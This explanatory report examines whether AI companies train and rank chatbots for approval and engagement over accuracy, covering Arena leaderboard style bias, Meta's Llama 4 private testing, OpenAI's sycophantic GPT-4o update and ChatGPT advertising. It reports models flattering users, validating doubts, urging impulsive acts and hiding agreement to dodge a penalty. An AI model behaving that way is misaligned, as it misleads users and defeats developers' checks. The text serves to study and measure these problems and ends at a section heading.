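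Developers can also counteract this effect. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the café example the right amount is 0.41, the flattering answer's entire advantage. This would stop training from making flattery more common, but the model would still flatter half the time, as it did before. They did not test the method themselves, but they cite a 2024 paper by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The main difficulty is detecting agreement, because a chatbot can endorse a mistake by what it leaves out, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to avoid it that way.

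The remedies can make a model somewhat less popular, at least at first, as the complaints about GPT-5 suggest. The examples of GPT-5 and the newer Claude that told Chen to send his email are only anecdotes, but they illustrate that developers can change how sycophantic a model is. They also matter because the experiments above tested chatbots from 2025 or earlier. The rate at which GPT-4o sided with people on Reddit is weak evidence of the rate for a model released this autumn, which could be lower or, if the developer has trained harder on ratings, higher.

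Users may also come to value candour. Someone whose chatbot has saved her from a bad lease may trust it more than one that praised her, but a single conversation would not reveal this. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions straight after the exchange, when flattery has the greatest advantage.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A company with a popular chatbot could settle most of this. It would start with one model and train four versions that differ only in their reward:

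- The first gets the company's usual rewards for correctness and expert approval, with no user data.
- The second adds users' thumbs-ups.
- The third adds return visits and session length instead.
- The fourth adds the verdicts that users give a month after the conversation.

The company should train each version several times, because two runs of the same process can give different results. It should also train each version at several strengths, because light training can reduce flattery that stronger training brings back.

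The first test would measure truthfulness. Researchers outside the company would ask every version factual questions in which the user states a belief. That belief would be correct half the time, so that a model couldn't score well by always disagreeing. They would also add tasks with planted faults, such as a budget that leaves out rent. About 3,900 questions per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 12%.

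Then the company would randomly assign consenting users to the versions for six months, leaving out people at risk of delusions or self-harm. It would record their ratings and visits, and ask them later whether the advice had worked. With about 40,000 people in each group, it could usually detect the difference if 50% of one group and 51% of another returned each month.

If the second version made more errors than the first, and the gap widened with harder training, Chen would be right about approval. If only the third version did so, engagement would be the cause. If neither did, the company's other rewards would be strong enough to keep its model honest, and the small models in the published experiments would have been a poor guide. The six months of use would also test the view of the market's defenders, who should expect users of the first version to give it fewer thumbs-ups in the first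 week but be more loyal by the end. If those users leave instead, honesty drives customers away even when they have had time to see its benefits.

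## Whether leaderboards based on popular votes reward style over accuracy

Edwin Chen's main example of a bad target for AI to optimise is Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Much of its voting data is public, so outsiders can check some of his claims about it.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In April 2025 they turned it into a company, LMArena, and promised that it would stay neutral, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. The company shortened its name to Arena in 2026. Venture capital firms own part of it, and its latest investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies,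 including the AI developers it ranks.

### From votes to rating points

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that most reward models use. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never met. The scale comes from chess. A model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and its lead in points is

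400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70

| Rating gap | Share of votes won by the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

The gaps at the top are now very small. In the general ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reproduced in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1501. Leaving ties aside, the first would beat the tenth in about 54 of every 100 votes. Chen says that ranking fifth puts business customers off, but the fifth model was only 21 points behind the first and would lose to it in about 53 of every 100 votes. The leader's own rating had a margin of error of 10 points either way.

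When models are this close, a small advantage in style can change their ranking. An extra 20 points would have moved the seventh-placed model to second.

### Length, bold type and emojis

LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, tested most of Chen's recipe for climbing it (bold type, emojis and length) in *Does style matter?* (2024). The paper opens with the puzzle of why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked above several larger ones that users elsewhere seemed to prefer.

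LMSYS added four style features to the formula, so that the odds of a win depend on the two models' strengths and on differences in the answers' length and their use of headers, lists and bold type. It measured each difference in proportion to the total, as (A − B)/(A + B). A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and what each model's rating would be without that help.

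In April 2025 the team repeated the analysis in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emojis and tone. The last column below gives the later estimates in rating points. Assuming the team scaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, each figure there is the gain for an answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on that feature.

| Feature | Estimate, 2024 | Estimate, 2025 | Approximate points, 2025 |
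|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | +41 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | +5 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | +3 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 | +2 |
| Emojis | not tested | −0.004 | −1 |

Chen is right about length, which matters far more than everything else in the table. Bold type helps very little. When LMSYS left length out of its calculation in 2024, bold type looked about three times as helpful, presumably because answers with a lot of it also tend to be long. Emojis did not raise a model's rating.

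They might still help indirectly, by making an answer sound cheerful. When an AI classifier sorted the answers by tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to people asking a chatbot to "roast" them.

Adjusting for style changed the 2024 ranking a good deal, though the top two models kept their places. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

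None of this tests the most serious part of Chen's claim, that style wins votes for wrong answers, because the adjustment doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A short, plain, false answer that convinces the voter still gets full credit. Votes won by flattery also count in full, because flattery isn't one of the features in the adjustment.

The adjustment can also remove credit for better answers. LMSYS points out that a model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right, so some of the 41 points for length may reflect better answers. Separating the two effects would require padding answers at random without changing their content, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

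The best evidence on how raters treat wrong answers comes from outside Arena. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled in different ways. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This supports Chen, although the raters were not Arena's visitors and the answers came from much older models. Arena could settle the question for its own site by fact-checking the answers in a random sample of votes and counting how often the false answer won.

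### Llama 4

Meta is the clearest example of a company aiming for a high ranking. When it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That score put the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version that people could download was a different one.

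LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. It also added the public version to the site, where it came 32nd.

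Meta responded that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental.

The case also gives a rough idea of how much style control misses. With style control on, the experimental model fell only from 2nd to 5th. If its advantage over the public version had come only from length and formatting, it should have fallen much further. The rest of the advantage must have come from things style control didn't cover, such as tone, or from answers that were better in some way voters cared about.

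The public model's 32nd place is not a reliable measure of its quality. The Decoder noted that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same list, and that many of the gaps were marginal. On an index of standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the public Maverick scored 49, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research institute was then tracking. The lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but the votes seem to have placed the public version of Maverick too low and the other version too high.

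### The best of 27

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site beforehand and that Google had tested ten. Companies could test several versions under false names and publish the score of only one.

Publishing only the highest score inflates ratings even if all the versions are the same. Suppose a company enters several copies of a model whose true rating is 1503 and publishes the best result. Each copy collects enough votes for a margin of error of about ±20, so luck typically moves its score by about 10 points (one standard deviation).

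| Copies tested | Expected best score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1503 | 0 |
| 2 | 1509 | 6 |
| 10 | 1518 | 15 |
| 27 | 1523 | 20 |
| 50 | 1525 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The first gap is well within the margins of error, and the second is slightly larger than luck would usually produce.

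The researchers also object to unequal access to data. A company whose models appear more often sees more of what visitors ask, and they estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on ordinary examples and then on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little, as one would expect if a company can train for the ranking without making its model better in general.

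Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they say they began the study because their model seemed to be getting too few votes. The paper did later pass peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

### What Arena said in reply

Arena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could have models tested. It said that larger companies test more models because they build more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

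Arena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions (elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20). Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers chose to let the simulated versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation above also gives 11 points for 50 copies if the margin of error is ±10 instead of ±20. The inflation shrinks further after release, because new votes don't favour the copy that was lucky in testing. If a model has 3,000 votes from testing and collects 3,000 new ones, about half of the inflation disappears.

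Arena therefore has the stronger argument about luck. But real versions of a model differ from one another. Suppose that how much people like the 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, as before. The winner will then score about 45 points above the average version. Roughly 9 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in, but the other 36 will remain however many people vote.

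Arena counts this as a service because it "helps providers identify their best models", which is true if the best model is the one people like most. For Chen's argument, this is the more worrying part. Singh and colleagues write that developers usually finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena can decide which one they release. Choosing this way favours likeable models, as A/B tests do, and if the extra appeal came from longer or more cheerful answers, further voting would not reveal that.

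Arena was also right that ArenaHard is not the same as Arena, because it uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues defend it as a stand-in because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a model can score well with an AI judge without being better. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

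### Why anyone would count votes

Most of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as writing a letter to a landlord or planning a birthday party, has no single correct answer, and a test that leaves out these requests misses much of what chatbots are for. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, which makes its test harder to memorise than the fixed benchmarks that Chen distrusts.

LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million users a month in 150 countries. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that measuring the real usefulness of AI requires putting it "in the hands of real users".

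Some of that use may be less real than the rest. The examples that LMArena published with its study of tone include a riddle about how many sisters Sally has and a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The people who asked these were testing the model and don't have to live with its advice. They may know how many sisters Sally has, so their votes can reflect accuracy. But someone who asks because she doesn't know the answer, as with the café budget, has to judge by how the response sounds.

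Chen proposes instead that experts slowly check answers in their own fields. This would catch more errors, but it costs more, involves fewer people and requires someone to choose the experts. Popular votes are probably better for judging answers about everyday matters such as planning a birthday party.

Arena has also changed since 2025. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised to mark the models it retires. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. UA.News reports that Arena has since added a ranking for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its users and developers intend. The ranking covers unauthorised actions, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task.

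### The rankings in late 2026

AI companies still follow Arena's rankings, and they now pay for its services. LMArena said in January 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". Its annualised sales were $30 million in December 2025 and, by Arena's account, $100 million in June 2026. These sales show demand for information from the votes, but a developer could use the same report to make a model more charming or to find out where it gives lawyers poor answers. The sales don't confirm Chen's story that researchers need a higher leaderboard rank to get promoted.

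OpenAI's position makes that story harder to believe of the whole industry. None of its models was in the top ten of the general ranking in the third week of November. In October its GPT-5.5 had entered the list in 29th place, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Either OpenAI is not trying very hard to win these votes, or it is trying and failing. In both cases, it has kept releasing models that rank well below the leaders.

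The general ranking also seems to be poor at separating newer models from older ones. Claude Fable 5.2, new in November, had 1503 points, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 4.6. In the previous week's list, also from IT之家, Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482 points, well below Opus 4.6, which it was presumably meant to improve on.

The result was different in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, where Fable 5.2 led Fable 5.1 by 96 points in the same week, enough to win about 63 votes in 100. The two ran at slightly different settings, which may explain some of the gap. Visitors can click on a web page to see whether it works, but a paragraph of advice is much harder to check. Votes may therefore reflect quality better when voters can check the work, just as ratings did in the training experiments. Everyday questions may also have become too easy to separate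 good models from very good ones.

The alignment ranking comes closest to measuring honesty, and its order differs greatly from that of the popular vote. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models lead the preliminary version, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. None of the leading models was in the top ten of the general ranking in November. The contrast is only suggestive, because the alignment ranking is new and mixes honesty with other kinds of good behaviour.

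## What AI companies measure, reward and promise

AI companies mostly keep their internal rewards and targets private, unlike Arena's votes, which are public. The evidence comes from documents in which companies choose what to disclose, journalists quoting unnamed employees, and inferences from how products behave. The most detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, and we can learn little from it about companies that have published and leaked less.

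### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI explained in its second account of the episode that its engineers often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them.

One of them was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI called an "additional reward signal". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had said it already used such clicks to teach its models. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI had been training on the clicks in some form for a while and the update gave them more influence. In that case, the April model came from taking an ordinary practice too far, not from a one-off experiment. Neither account gives the weight assigned to the clicks, so outsiders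 can't tell how much their influence grew.

OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

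OpenAI released the model despite its testers' unease, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to withdraw the model completely, which took about 24 hours.

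OpenAI's admission that it trained on users' approval, and overrode its testers because other users approved, is credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the causes is less reliable. OpenAI called that explanation an "early assessment" and had obvious reasons to prefer a story in which several innocent changes interacted badly.

OpenAI wrote little about engagement in its own account. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, provides some of the missing detail. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more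 likely to come back the next day.

Return visits seem to have helped HH win, but that doesn't mean OpenAI trained the model on them. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams later traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. On this evidence, users' approval shaped the model, and OpenAI chose it partly for engagement. The claim about engagement relies on unnamed sources, though it fits OpenAI's remark that it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests.

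HH is also a rare case where we can compare approval with engagement, and the two moved in the same direction. The experiments on small models measured only ratings, so they could not show this. But HH is one model in one short test, and after it was released to everyone, the company's most vocal users hated it.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that it had restored a version with more balanced responses. But that version, known as GG and dating from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman described on X as too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG had improved performance in maths, science and coding. When a company releases several changes together, it can end up keeping some flattery to preserve the other improvements.

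### Return visits and the "Code Orange"

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said, because researchers didn't see why it should matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the Times reports, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

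Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, defended the practice on the record, saying that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that a returning user shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This defence has some merit, because a chatbot that fixes a problem in one message will do badly on session length but may do well on return visits. People go back to things that work, but they also go back to things that flatter them. The café owner who spent every evening on her menu would have raised the return rate, and so would a customer who came back because her chatbot had earned her trust by warning her about the rent. OpenAI would need another measure to tell the two apart.

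The most direct evidence of an engagement target is from October 2025. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

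OpenAI could meet a target of 5% more daily users without anyone staying longer on each visit. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose 40% of them used it on any given day. That would mean 320 million daily users, with the average person using it 2.8 days a week. A 5% increase would bring the daily total to 336 million. OpenAI could get there with 40 million new weekly users who have the same habits, or if existing users used it 2.94 days a week, which is about one extra day every seven weeks.

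A team could meet this target honestly, by fixing bugs or launching in another country. But Turley's reported message connected the shortfall to the model's personality, which suggests that changing the personality might be an easier way. Some users who had objected to the less flattering GPT-5 complained that they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers can now choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality. It is plausible that OpenAI made this change to reach its target, but that is an inference, and the company could also have been giving adults something they had loudly asked for.

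Altman raised the alarm again on 1 December 2025, in a memo that called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025), summarising reports in the Wall Street Journal and The Information, listed the improvements he wanted as speed, reliability and personalisation. A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that much of the effort was about improving the models faster in "focus areas", according to Fortune (2025).

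Customers with work to do would ask for speed and reliability, so this memo is poor evidence for Chen's view. Personalisation could be evidence either way. A chatbot that remembers its user's budget gives better advice, but OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

In their investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report return visits and daily users as the measures, and describe no target for session length. Chen worried about that kind of target when he imagined companies aiming for a billion minutes of conversation.

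### A promise about time spent

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called advertising "a last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" (The Hacker News, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Altman said that many people wanted to use a lot of AI without paying, and that the company would not accept money to influence answers.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles for ads. The first four were that ads would support the company's mission, ads would not affect answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalisation or pay for a version without ads. The fifth, on long-term value, includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI planned to show ads below answers to adults in the United States on the free version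 and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

The fifth principle is the plainest statement about engagement that any company in this debate has made, but it covers only the time people spend. It doesn't cover return visits, daily users or the number of conversations, so OpenAI could keep its promise while pursuing exactly the target that the Times described. That would suit advertisers too, since a person who asks one question about shoes every day sees more ads than a person who spends an hour on one such question every month.

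The promise that ads won't influence answers has a similar gap. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is "most helpful to you". If OpenAI judges helpfulness partly by thumbs-ups, an answer can flatter the user even when no advertiser has influenced it.

When OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) restated the company's principles. The paragraph on long-term value was now about making ads more relevant, and the closing list of things that "will always remain true" covered answers, privacy and control but not time spent. OpenAI hadn't withdrawn its January promise about time spent, and it may simply have been writing a shorter post. But the test did link ads to how much people could use ChatGPT, because free users who refused ads got fewer messages a day.

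### Zoë Hitzig's warning

Hitzig, an economist and poet who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the same week. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished, she wrote that she doesn't consider ads immoral and accepts that they can keep AI available to people who can't pay $200 a month. She objects to basing ads on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and beliefs about God. People shared these things partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda, and she argues that such ads could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

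Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because the company was building an "economic engine" that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it promised users control over their data and votes on policy changes, then abandoned the votes. She also suspected that the erosion had already begun at OpenAI, writing that it reportedly optimised for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". Although Hitzig had worked at the company, she based this claim on press reports and her own inference, which she marked with "likely".

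Her proposals try not to rely on anyone's good intentions. Businesses that replace workers with AI could pay a surcharge that funds free access, much as American telephone companies pay towards rural lines. A board that includes users' representatives could have binding power over which conversations advertisers may benefit from. Or a cooperative could control the data, as MIDATA does in Switzerland, where members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

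OpenAI's executives have answered this kind of worry mainly by pointing to access. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at Davos three weeks before Hitzig's essay that the mission was AGI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Benji Shomair, who oversees making money from ChatGPT and previously helped build Meta's advertising business, later ranked the company's priorities as user trust, then user value, then advertiser value. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, he added that partners sometimes ask for things OpenAI refuses to do. Samantha Jacobson, another executive, promised to protect trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* countered that Facebook had also made privacy promises and faced a $5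 billion penalty in 2019.

These answers defend having ads, which Hitzig had mostly conceded, but don't address what would stop future managers from changing the order of priorities.

So far the record supports a mild version of her prediction. OpenAI says it has kept ads labelled and separate, but it has steadily widened what the ad system may do. In January it planned to match ads to the current conversation. By February it was also using past chats and past reactions to ads. In August, OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads might draw on a user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. By then ads ran in more than 40 countries. In September, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, it began testing Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that a business pays for and people can talk to after clicking an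 ad.

None of this breaks a published promise, but Sponsored Agents reduce how much the promise about answers protects users. ChatGPT's own answers may remain independent, but with one click a user can end up confiding in a chatbot operated on the seller's behalf.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI engineering leads Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam published a description of how ChatGPT's ad system picks ads. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation, infers the user's goal and writes search queries for suitable ads. The system then filters and scores the results and holds an auction among the best. Sometimes it shows no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

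Staff gave an example in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. If someone planning a trip to Yosemite mentioned that she had booked her hotel and wanted to hike, the system would skip hotels and look for hiking shoes. If the shoes went on sale a few days later, it might show her the offer while she was asking for help with a work email. OpenAI says that the orchestrator puts value to the user ahead of value to the advertiser, and that it runs separately from the model that writes the answers.

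The auction resembles a second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays, so advertisers have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. In a common version (OpenAI's formula may differ), the system ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the chance that the user will click, so the highest bid doesn't always win. Suppose one shoe company bids $3 a click and 2% of viewers would click its ad, which makes each showing worth 6 cents. A smaller company bids $2, but 4% would click, so each showing is worth 8 cents. The smaller company wins and pays just enough per click to match its rival's 6 cents a showing, which is 6 cents divided by 4%, or $1.50.

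This is good for a small company that sells the shoes a user wants. It also means the ad system learns from clicks, as a social media feed does. That need not affect the answers above the ads if the two are really kept separate. Charging by the click, which OpenAI says is now common on its platform, still leaves an incentive to increase use, because twice as many conversations offer roughly twice as many chances of a click.

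AdExchanger also asked about keeping people on the site, and Asad Awan, who leads engineering for the ads product, said OpenAI isn't using ads to make users stay longer or scroll more. His statement is narrower than the January principle, which was about ChatGPT as a whole.

The staff described a rule on sensitive topics that seems looser than the one OpenAI announced in January, when it said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics during its test. Datta said the system distinguishes between someone discussing their own mental illness, where ads are forbidden, and someone learning about mental illness in general, where an ad may be acceptable. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a frightened person often begins by asking about an illness in general.

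### Which promises an outsider could check

All these descriptions come from OpenAI. Advertisers can't confirm them because they see only totals such as views and clicks, and Vijaye Raji, a senior executive at the company, has said they should not expect reports on the prompts behind their ads. In its interview *‘There’s two ways to build these platforms’*, Digiday found OpenAI's head of advertising much less forthcoming about independent verification than about new features. Even so, some promises are much easier to check than others.

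| Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI labels ads and keeps them apart from answers | Yes, with a free account |
| Anthropic runs no ads on Claude | Yes, by using Claude |
| No ads near sensitive topics | Partly. Test accounts could find failures but not show how often real users meet them |
| Ads don't influence answers | Partly, by comparing many answers |
| Advertisers don't see conversations | Partly. Advertisers know what they receive, but not what they might receive in future |
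| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent | No. This needs the company's targets, rewards and A/B test results |
| OpenAI will block a launch over sycophancy even if A/B tests look good | No. Outsiders see only the models that OpenAI releases |

OpenAI made the last promise after the GPT-4o episode, and it may be the most valuable of the seven because it addresses the decision that went wrong. A later model that flattered people would cast doubt on the promise, but one that didn't would be weak evidence that OpenAI had kept it, since the company may not have had to hold back a model that scored well.

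Researchers could test answer independence quite cheaply. Because free users can refuse ads, they could set up two groups of accounts on the same version of ChatGPT, one with ads and one without, and ask both for advice on hiking shoes. If ads raised a brand's chance of a mention from 10% to 13%, about 1,800 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. But if OpenAI trained its model to favour advertisers in general, this test would miss it, because both groups would get the same biased advice. To detect that, the researchers would also have to track how often ChatGPT mentioned brands before and after they started advertising, and compare them with brands that never did.

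Anthropic's promise is easy to check, and the company could make it easily because it depends much less on people who don't pay. Hitzig points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. Anthropic has also used the promise in its marketing. Its Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 mocked chatbots with ads, and in one a therapist interrupts his advice to plug a dating site. AdExchanger reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose 11% after the game. This gives some support to the view that the market rewards trustworthy products, although any funny commercial shown to that audience would probably have won some downloads.

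### Chatbots sold as company

Some companies' products plainly show that they want users to become attached. Character.AI built its business on invented characters for people to talk to. In 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok, and Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of AI-generated videos, though OpenAI has since closed its version, Sora. For a company selling companionship or entertainment, engagement is more than a proxy, because time with the product is much of what customers are buying.

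OpenAI saw early how this can go wrong. In 2020, before ChatGPT, an app called Replika used OpenAI's language model to give people AI friends. Many users fell in love with them, Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When the company began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff argued that allowing the app was too risky, others that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

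Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Reporters can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway, but the cases do show that a general-purpose assistant can become a companion without being marketed as one. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI moved closer to marketing ChatGPT as a companion, with friendlier personalities and a plan to allow erotic conversations for adults.

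In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. A humanlike voice didn't make people more attached, although the researchers had suspected it would. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This weakens the case for treating heavy use as a sign of value, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

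OpenAI's own figures suggest that strong attachment is uncommon. After releasing GPT-5, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

### What people use ChatGPT for

Most people talk to ChatGPT for more ordinary reasons. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist of 1.58 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and looking for information (21.3%) together made up more than three quarters of use. The Pew survey that Kotran cites, in which searching for information came first, is consistent with this.

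This weakens the comparison with social media. People often open a feed without a particular aim, whereas someone who wants a cover letter knows when she has it and may notice if it is bad. A teaser at the end of the answer can waste a minute of her time, but it can't easily keep her there all evening.

The same study has less comfortable findings. In June 2024, messages unrelated to work made up 53% of the total, and a year later they made up 73%. Messages about work more than tripled in that time, but the others grew eightfold. The argument that professionals keep chatbots accurate therefore covers a shrinking share of what people do on the consumer plans. (The study left out the plans that OpenAI sells to businesses, where the share of work is presumably much higher.)

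Guidance, the largest category, is also where flattery does the most harm and where users find it hardest to check the answer. A practical question can also be personal. If the café owner's conversations had been in the sample, the researchers would probably have classed her budget as guidance and her menu as writing, and counted her month of evenings with the chatbot as practical use, even though it never mentioned the rent.

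## Where the money, computing power and research effort go

Most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans are unrelated to work, but OpenAI now says it earns most of its revenue from businesses. That complicates Edwin Chen's claim that chasing popularity diverts the industry from science. If he is right, products built to hold attention should be using a large share of the companies' chips and researchers, or earning enough that managers want to give them more. The figures for 2026 are incomplete, but most suggest that software for automating programming and office work competes with science for resources more than those products do.

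### What advertising earns

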